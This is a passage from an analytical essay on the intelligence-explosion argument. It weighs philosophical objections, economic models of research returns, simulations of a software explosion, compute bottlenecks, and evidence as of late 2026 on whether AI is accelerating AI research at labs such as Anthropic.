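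Walsh adds that some problems are too hard for any computer, however fast, and that intelligence may have limits not far above the human level. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has real limits, but concludes that AI could still do substantially better than people. None of these replies shows that AI would improve quickly. Even if the final limit is a million times the human level, engineers may need decades to get past the next obstacle, and this is the part of Thorstad's objection that matters for a fast takeoff.

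Thorstad's last objection is that growth in hardware has not brought similar growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, and found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in all five.

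If research output behaves like this, the reply about chips fails. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds one unit of research output. Going from two units to three raises output by 50 per cent, but going from seven to eight raises it by just over 14 per cent, and later gains are smaller still. The loop would fall below the returns threshold after about seven doublings.

But whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale. In chess, for example, adding a fixed number of rating points multiplies the odds of winning. Better programs can also achieve more with less hardware. According to Yudkowsky, the chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at about a fifth of that speed. If the two ratings are comparable, Deep Rybka would have taken about 95 per cent of the points in a match.

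Thorstad asks his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has kept growing exponentially. Chess ratings and the odds of winning are poor measures for judging a takeoff. It would be better to measure how many human researchers an AI can replace, or how much sooner a project finishes with its help.

### Is there one quantity that can grow?

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. A person can be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at judging character, and an AI's abilities might be even more uneven. If these critics are right, it makes no sense to say that intelligence grows by 10 per cent a round.

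Chalmers answers by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He starts with an ability, G, that brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G whenever it increases. Programming might be an example. He then takes another ability people care about, H, such as a kind of scientific reasoning. If G keeps growing, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H, then H will eventually grow beyond any limit too.

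"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose that scientific reasoning (H) doubles only when programming ability (G) becomes a thousand times as great. A hundredfold increase in programming ability would then raise scientific reasoning by only 59 per cent. Chalmers offers the partial remedy that a designer can build an ability into something else without having it. A machine that was a superb programmer but a poor chemist might write a program that was a superb chemist.

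Hutter mostly agrees with this but thinks it leaves open what an intelligence explosion would be like, and whether anyone would notice one. He imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. If everything in their world speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice no change. People outside can follow events in slow motion for a while but soon fall too far behind. In the end they may see only what looks like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from it. Computing speed would then have exploded, perhaps without anyone observing an explosion of intelligence. Hutter therefore distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and intelligence itself from a numerical score such as IQ.

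Yudkowsky is less worried about definitions, since they can't change what a machine can do. He argues that if a machine could invent molecular technology and build structures around stars, it would hardly matter whether anyone called it intelligent.

Chalmers's answer is mostly enough for the question of takeoff. The loop requires only that AI keep getting better at AI research, which people can judge from the results without a theory of general intelligence. But a takeoff ends with AI far beyond human ability in general. If AI became superb at improving AI but stayed mediocre at everything else, the loop would run without producing a takeoff.

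### One project or the whole economy?

Even if every premise is true, the growth in intelligence could happen inside one project or across the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts on this question, most of them from 2008. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool. It makes tools that improve each other, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to continue until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

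Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in such an important technology, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

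Yudkowsky thought the main difference was how directly a group's output improves the group itself. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not improve its members' brains. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky contrasted countries with species. China's economy was then growing faster than Australia's, at about 8 per cent a year compared with 3, partly because China could cheaply import knowledge produced elsewhere. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that improved human brains, so they fell further behind.

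The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI projects are more like countries or like species. Hanson listed conditions that would keep competitors close, including information leaks, shared standards and firms that depend on each other for supplies. He thought leaks explained why the gains from farming and industry were less lopsided than those from earlier transitions. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that one project could not easily use another's improvements. In 2013 he still leaned towards a single winner, but the rapid progress of chess programs after their developers began sharing code had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

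The speed of growth also affects how much a lead matters. If ability doubles every three months, a project that is a week ahead is about 5 per cent more able than its rival. If ability doubles every day, a week's lead makes the project 128 times as able. Very fast growth therefore favours a single winner unless rivals can copy improvements almost at once. Hanson, however, expected gains to spread widely even in an economy that doubled within months.

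### Which premises are matters of measurement

Some parts of the argument follow from definitions or arithmetic, while others depend on how AI research turns out. The table separates them.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build human-level AI | Mostly factual | Whether the brain is a machine, and what AI systems can do |
| Improving an extendible method gives AI beyond human level | Conceptual, true by definition | Nothing to measure, except whether a given method is extendible |
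| Repeated gains of a fixed percentage pass any level | Conceptual, true by arithmetic | Nothing to measure |
| The argument can do without a single quantity called intelligence | Conceptual | Whether Chalmers's restatement is valid |
| Better AI researchers bring proportionate gains, or gains that shrink slowly enough | Measurement | How much each round adds, and how much more work the next one takes |
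| Other abilities rise along with skill at AI research | Measurement | Results on many kinds of task |
| The rounds are short | Measurement | The length of training runs, experiments and other delays |
| No defeater intervenes | Forecast | Laws, wars, and the choices of companies and governments |

The conceptual claims would be equally true if the growth in intelligence took a thousand years. The case for fast takeoff depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long each round takes, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had direct measurements of either for AI research.

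## Whether AI research yields enough to sustain a runaway

Economists have long studied how much progress a given amount of research yields, and several recent models of AI self-improvement start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each of them is. The two exponents describe different kinds of diminishing returns:

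- λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers raise the pace by only 52 per cent.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the problem that Thorstad compared to fishing. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve 29 per cent less percentage growth each time the technology doubles.

If β is above zero, technology grows by a smaller and smaller percentage when the number of human researchers is fixed. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had too.

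### AI in place of human researchers

To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work it does with a given amount of computing power. Once AI does all the research, total research labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this is the power law dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software raises the growth rate by supplying more research labour, which multiplies the rate by A^λ, but progress also gets harder as the easy ideas are used up, which divides the rate by A^β. So p is above 1, and the doublings get shorter, exactly when λ is larger than β.

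The research returns r lead to the same condition. Suppose that human research effort grows at a steady rate, so that cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort does. Efficiency also grows at a steady rate if the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems, which requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of L. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort, so r = λ/β. This is above 1 exactly when p is, although the two numbers differ, since p = 1 + β(r − 1). (Ord goes through the same substitution in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but uses the letter r for the exponent p.)

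r is useful because people can estimate it from human research, before AI takes over the work. This only works if L = CA fairly describes AI labour, which Tadepalli doubts. The formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord thinks the model may err in the other direction and calls it something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than improving efficiency.

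### Two cases on either side of the threshold

If C is fixed, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2, p is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, all the doublings together take about 45 months, at which point the equation's solution becomes infinite.

Raising β to 0.75 lowers r to 0.8 and p to 0.85, so each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last and growth never reaches infinity. The table shows the factor by which the software's efficiency grows in each case, and in the borderline case where every doubling takes three months.

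| Research returns r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 2,150 | 12 million |
| 1 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 66 | 270 |

The cases differ enormously after three years, but only by a factor of two after one. Over one year, the length of the first doubling matters far more. If it took half a month instead of three months, software with an r of only 0.8 would become about 5,400 times as efficient within a year, even though its progress kept slowing. A loop below the returns threshold could therefore still produce a fast takeoff if it started quickly enough.

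Whether r is above 1 matters more for how long the speed-up lasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a naive extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. With computing power fixed and AI doing all the research, an r below 1 would mean that the acceleration does not compound.

### Estimates from human research

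Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months while effort doubles every 12.6 months, r is 1.4. Eth and Davidson relied on such ratios and took most of their figures from researchers at the institute Epoch AI.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) sets out the statistical methods and applies them to five kinds of software. For four of the five, it gives ranges that should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability.

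| Field | What the software does | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Plays chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | Recognises images | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Finds the best plan within fixed limits | 0.25 to 3.10 |

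Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, summarises these results as returns of about 1.25. Its default values are λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, so p is 1.08 and each doubling takes about 5 per cent less time than the last. But it also allows β to vary over roughly a factor of ten, so plenty of possible values fall on both sides of the threshold.

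The five fields do not include language modelling. Davidson and Houlden report that a preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested a somewhat higher r for language models than for computer vision.

A more basic weakness of the method is that the ratio of growth rates equals λ/β only if both rates have settled to steady values. If a field stays at 100 researchers and keeps making progress, effort isn't growing, so the ratio is infinite no matter how hard ideas are getting to find. Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing the growth rates probably overestimates the returns in chess by a lot, and they prefer methods that fit the whole history of a field. Two years later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists the returns to research when growth isn't steady among the things economists have yet to measure.

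Researchers also have to choose a measure of effort, such as staff, salaries, published papers or computing time, and each may give a different r. In a case study of economy-wide productivity, Erdil and colleagues found remarkably weak statistical evidence that the usual measure of research effort affected productivity. An r calculated from an input that may not drive progress means very little.

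### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

The estimates are for human researchers whose computing power kept growing. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started with the figure for computer vision and adjusted it five times to apply to AI researchers using a fixed stock of computers.

| Reason for the change | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
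| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolds bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that come with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments are larger than the margin by which the result passes the threshold. Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2 to account for more capable AI, after experiments with small models suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If more capable AI added nothing and the other steps stayed the same, r would be about 0.6. The correction for the scale of hardware compares two estimates for image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which looked at a fixed level of performance,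 found that it doubled every 16 months. Without this correction, r would be about 2.1.

Davidson and Houlden let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with every doubling of r within that range equally likely. About 58 per cent of the distribution lies above 1, which is why they say progress will "probably" accelerate. That percentage reflects their uncertainty, and a different judgement at any of the five steps would change it.

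In a later post, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) returns to the effect of growing hardware. Some algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If a company finds such an algorithm and then trains with far more computing power, it will measure a large efficiency gain that it could not have had on its old machines. Davidson accepts that this inflates r but expects the effect to be small.

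The post gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests both sets of algorithms at the 2025 scale, the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient. Measured in doublings, that gain is about a quarter smaller, so r would be about a quarter lower. The correction in the table above, from 3 to 1.7, is larger than this reduction.

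Davidson expects a small effect because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, which gives computing power little time to grow between comparisons. This is more reassuring about companies' own figures than about the public estimates, which use research results from many different years. Davidson asks companies to publish both versions of the comparison, which would help settle the question.

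### Simulations of a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. Computing power stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses to check results or consider the risks.

Progress would speed up by much less than 900 times, because experiments need computers as well as researchers. In the simulation, total research input is labour times computing power, each raised to an exponent, and the two exponents add up to 1. If both exponents are 0.5 and λ is 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, and having each of them think 30 times as fast adds a further 5.5-fold, for a total of 15-fold. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 2 to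 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy gains.

The simulation also caps software at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the cap. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values. They converted software progress into years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, assuming that better software had supplied half of that recent progress.

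| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, so the change in the first row would be large, especially as it would start from AI that matches human researchers. Davidson and Houlden use a rough conversion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by which six years of progress might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones.

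Runaway feedback accounts for less of this than one might expect. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of overall progress. That is more than the three years in the first row. With the median values, each doubling initially takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. The simulated explosion comes largely from the jump at the start, and r mainly keeps progress in these runs from slowing down too soon. But Davidson and Houlden think the ten-year result also requires returns to stay favourable and the ceiling to be more than 10 orders of magnitude away.

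Nobody knows the limit on how efficiently AI can learn. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10²⁸ operations, roughly 10,000 times the 10²⁴ that a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then add guesses about how much better than a human a machine could learn, for example because people spend few of their waking hours studying anything relevant to their work. In a comment below the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the two agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

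### Loops that help each other

A software loop that is too weak to run away by itself might still do so if other feedback loops reinforce it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

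In a simple case, AI does all the research on both software and chips. The amount of research it can do depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so progress in either field speeds up both. Under Jones's equation, growth then accelerates if the two fields' values of r add up to more than 1. Software with an r of 0.8 would fizzle out alone, but it would run away if combined with chips whose r was 0.3.

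Similarly, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev shows that shared improvements can push an industry past the threshold even when no single company has reached it. This supports Hanson's side of an old argument, that growth would take place across the economy rather than inside one project.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research and just 5 per cent of research in other fields, and growth reaches infinity within six years. But six years is much longer than the months that define a fast takeoff, and we can't infer from the date of the infinity how much of the growth happens in the last few months. Ord, and Li and colleagues, have also shown that the model would no longer reach infinity if each cycle had a minimum length, though growth might still be very rapid.

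### Computing power for experiments

The strongest doubts about a software explosion concern experiments. Researchers who think 30 times as fast still have to wait for their tests to run, and they have to share the same computers.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it always can, though each further missing experiment takes more thinking to replace. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1. If labour and computing power each have an exponent of 0.5, and one ignores duplicated effort, 900 times as much labour makes progress 30 times as fast with computing power fixed. If instead each advance needs a month of thinking followed by a month of experiments, and neither can replace the other, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. Labour and computing power have always grown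 together, so it is hard to tell from past records which assumption is better.

People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers get more out of each experiment. They can test ideas on smaller models, choose tests more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Davidson and Houlden also argue that the most informative experiments may be those close in size to the best current models. Companies can't run more of these than before, because the models have grown as fast as the available computing power. If so, software has improved quickly without more of the experiments that matter most.

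The available figures for how much AI progress depends on computing power differ. The forecast *AI 2027* surveyed AI researchers, who expected to progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22 for computing power. Greenblatt has used a formula with exponents of 0.45 for computing power and 0.55 for labour, in which the same cut would slow progress by about 65 per cent. The first figure comes from asking people to imagine a situation they have never been in, and the second is a modelling choice.

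Tadepalli (2026) applied Greenblatt's formula to Anthropic in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli pointed out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers. With this taken into account, AI's share came to less than half. If that is right, people who extend the recent acceleration into a world of fixed computing power are relying on growth in computing power that would have stopped.

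The same mistake can distort r. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Suppose, for illustration, that over the same period research staff grew by half each year and computing power for experiments grew fourfold each year. Dividing by the growth of staff alone gives an r of 4.4, far above the threshold. Counting both inputs with Greenblatt's exponents gives 2.1. If computing power stops growing, only labour can drive the loop, so the relevant returns are 0.55 times as large, or about 1.2. The same figures can therefore imply an almost certain runaway or a borderline one, depending on how the analyst accounts for computing power.

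Some proposals for slowing AI down rely on computing power being a bottleneck. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting the share of their computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. So even people who expect an explosion think a shortage of computing power would delay it considerably, though not prevent it.

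### Retraining and tasks that resist automation

A company can use part of each software gain to shorten its training runs. If its software becomes four times as efficient, it can train a model with twice as much effective computing power in half the time. Splitting every gain this way makes progress slower than in a simulation that ignores training time, because half of the doublings in efficiency go into shortening training. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their simulation that works roughly like this, and their main conclusions held. This is consistent with Davidson's earlier finding that retraining delays an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent it.

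Tasks that AI can't do could be a more stubborn obstacle. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a very preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call them "weak links", since a chain of tasks can go only as fast as its slowest part. They found that in key sectors of the American economy, the productivity of machines and other capital had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of workers and general efficiency combined. Automation helps mainly because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. By the same logic, the tasks that people still do hold back everything else.

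Davidson and colleagues answer that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition for a fast takeoff. If people still do a tenth of the work in AI research, the speed-up is limited to tenfold. If their share then halves every six months, the limit rises to 20-fold after six months and 40-fold after a year. However good the AI becomes at its own tasks, the limit rises only as the human share falls. For a takeoff within months, AI would have to take over the last human tasks within months too.

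Tadepalli models this by separating gains in capability, which let AI take on more research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let it do more work on the tasks it already has. Both feed back into research. A measurement of r that covers only efficiency therefore omits one of the two ways the loop can strengthen and the main way it can stall.

### Chips, data and the share that algorithms supply

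Chip research has had much higher returns than AI software research seems to have. Research effort on chips doubled a little over four times between 1971 and 2014, while chip capacity doubled 21 or 22 times, which gives an r of about 5. The shortcut may exaggerate r, but it would have to do so by a factor of five for the true value to fall below the threshold. If AI took over chip research, the returns would probably be high enough for a runaway.

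Chip production is the slowest of the loops that Forethought compares. If a company replaces the chips in a tenth of its machines with ones twice as powerful, its total computing power rises by only a tenth. Chip production therefore matters mainly later, once the easier software gains have run out.

Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that software can achieve a lot without larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all earlier models, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If algorithms have contributed more than the half of progress that Davidson and Houlden assumed, a given speed-up of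 software research would produce more overall progress in a year. If they have contributed 80 per cent, an eightfold speed-up would bring 6.4 years' worth instead of four.

But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because the computing power for a final training run is separate from that used in all the experiments that made the run efficient. A company could train a model with little computing power after using far more on those experiments. Kaplan's evidence weakens the objection that an explosion would need ever larger training runs, but not the objection about experiments.

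Some of what people call algorithmic progress also comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years. That is less than twofold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold a year. Patel and Han used only public methods, studied only pretraining and limited runs to 10¹⁹ operations, and any of these could explain the difference. If the small scale explains much of it, a good part of recent progress depended on increasing computing power.

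Chan and colleagues say that shortages of data and computing power could each slow software progress. AI researchers might get around a data shortage by filtering existing text more cleverly or by writing new exercises with answers that a computer can check. This should be easier in mathematics and programming than in fields where results take years to arrive.

Kaplan's figure also affects how far a software explosion could go. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the first AI able to take over the research would need 10²⁸ operations to train, ten thousand times as many as a human lifetime of learning. If 10²⁶ is enough, full automation may arrive sooner and on cheaper hardware. But training would then take only a hundred times as many operations as a human lifetime of learning, leaving less room for improvement before AI had to learn more efficiently than people do.

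## What AI progress up to December 2026 shows

AI can improve very quickly without contributing to its own improvement. A company that buys twice as many computers every year may produce models that improve at a steady exponential pace, even if no model ever helps to build the next one. In the early stage of a runaway, AI would do a growing share of AI research, that research would speed up as a result, and the better AI it produced would speed it up further. Each of these links needs its own evidence, because human population kept growing at the expected pace even while one link in its feedback loop was failing.

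### Has the doubling time shortened?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, is the best-known long-running measure of AI progress. METR estimates it by giving AI systems many tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve showing how the systems' chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in early 2025.

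A runaway would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, so a doubling every 3.6 months is not itself a sign of one. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, compares several periods using an older and a newer set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time on 170 older tasks | Doubling time on 228 newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with older estimates for the earliest models) |
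| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is little more than half the average for 2019 to 2025, so the doubling time has shortened over the whole period. It is harder to tell whether it has shortened since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The November figure would continue that fall, but METR has changed its tasks since Greenblatt's estimates, and the table shows that a change of tasks can move the result by a month.

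Estimates are steadier when they come from a single set of tasks. On METR's 228 newer tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.7 months, almost the same pace that Kinniment and colleagues found a year later. The doubling time seems to have fallen by about half by 2025 and then stayed there.

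Part of the earlier fall may come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of just under four minutes. Models moved through the easier range over the next two years, when the trend seemed to steepen.

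A mild runaway could still go undetected in this data. If each doubling took 7 per cent less time than the last, a doubling time of 3.7 months would fall only to 2.8 months after four more doublings. METR (2026) puts the usual uncertainty about a single model's horizon at a factor of two in either direction.

### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR's collection had about 230 tasks in March 2026, none longer than 30 hours. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the times for the rest. If a model succeeds at almost every task, the collection provides little evidence of where its limit lies. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

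Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If three people each attempted 40 tasks of 40 hours, they would spend 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

Cotra's own forecast shows how easily a noisy estimate can mislead. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 result, she thought that guess was much too conservative, but it was close to the 27 hours METR reported in November. The two figures come from different tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

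The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

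METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level than in coding.

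This unevenness fits the way companies train their models, since reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Choosing a research direction is one such task.

### How much AI research AI does

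In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Chan and colleagues use these figures as evidence that AI is rapidly automating AI research. They also cite OpenAI's report in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

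The 26 per cent counts work that AI finishes while people supervise from a distance. It excludes work AI does under closer guidance, so it understates how much AI contributes. But a share of the work is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Two figures also fit almost any curve. The share reaches 100 per cent in November 2027 if it keeps rising by five percentage points a month, but 92 per cent in January 2027 if the odds keep growing at their current rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The results on judgement also suggest that the last part of the work may be the hardest to hand over.

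Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in research, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. They warn that a year's worth of advances might then take weeks, as Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Chan and colleagues consider this far from certain, because shortages of computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs or tasks that resist automation could prevent it.

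### Has research at Anthropic sped up?

The most direct evidence about the speed of AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

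The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives a ratio of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less specialised for benchmarks than others.

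"Twice as fast" here means gaining twice as many index points per year. The rate of progress has doubled only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level, which is as doubtful for this index as it is for chess ratings.

Readers outside METR can't check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

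A one-time jump in progress can also look like a faster pace. Based on public models alone, progress seems to have jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and otherwise kept its old pace, but Mowshowitz points out that scores for unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. A larger model could produce the jump without any feedback, so the steeper slope is what matters for runaway growth.

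METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli attributed less than half. The acceleration began around October 2025, but in March 2026, five months before Anthropic's August report, AI was still completing just 1 per cent of the research with only high-level supervision. AI working largely alone is therefore very unlikely to have started the acceleration, although AI under close supervision may have helped. METR also thought that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

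If AI has roughly doubled the pace, it must have multiplied the researchers' labour by much more. Cotra works this out in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and AI adds only labour, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, which is four to nine times.
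3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold. Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

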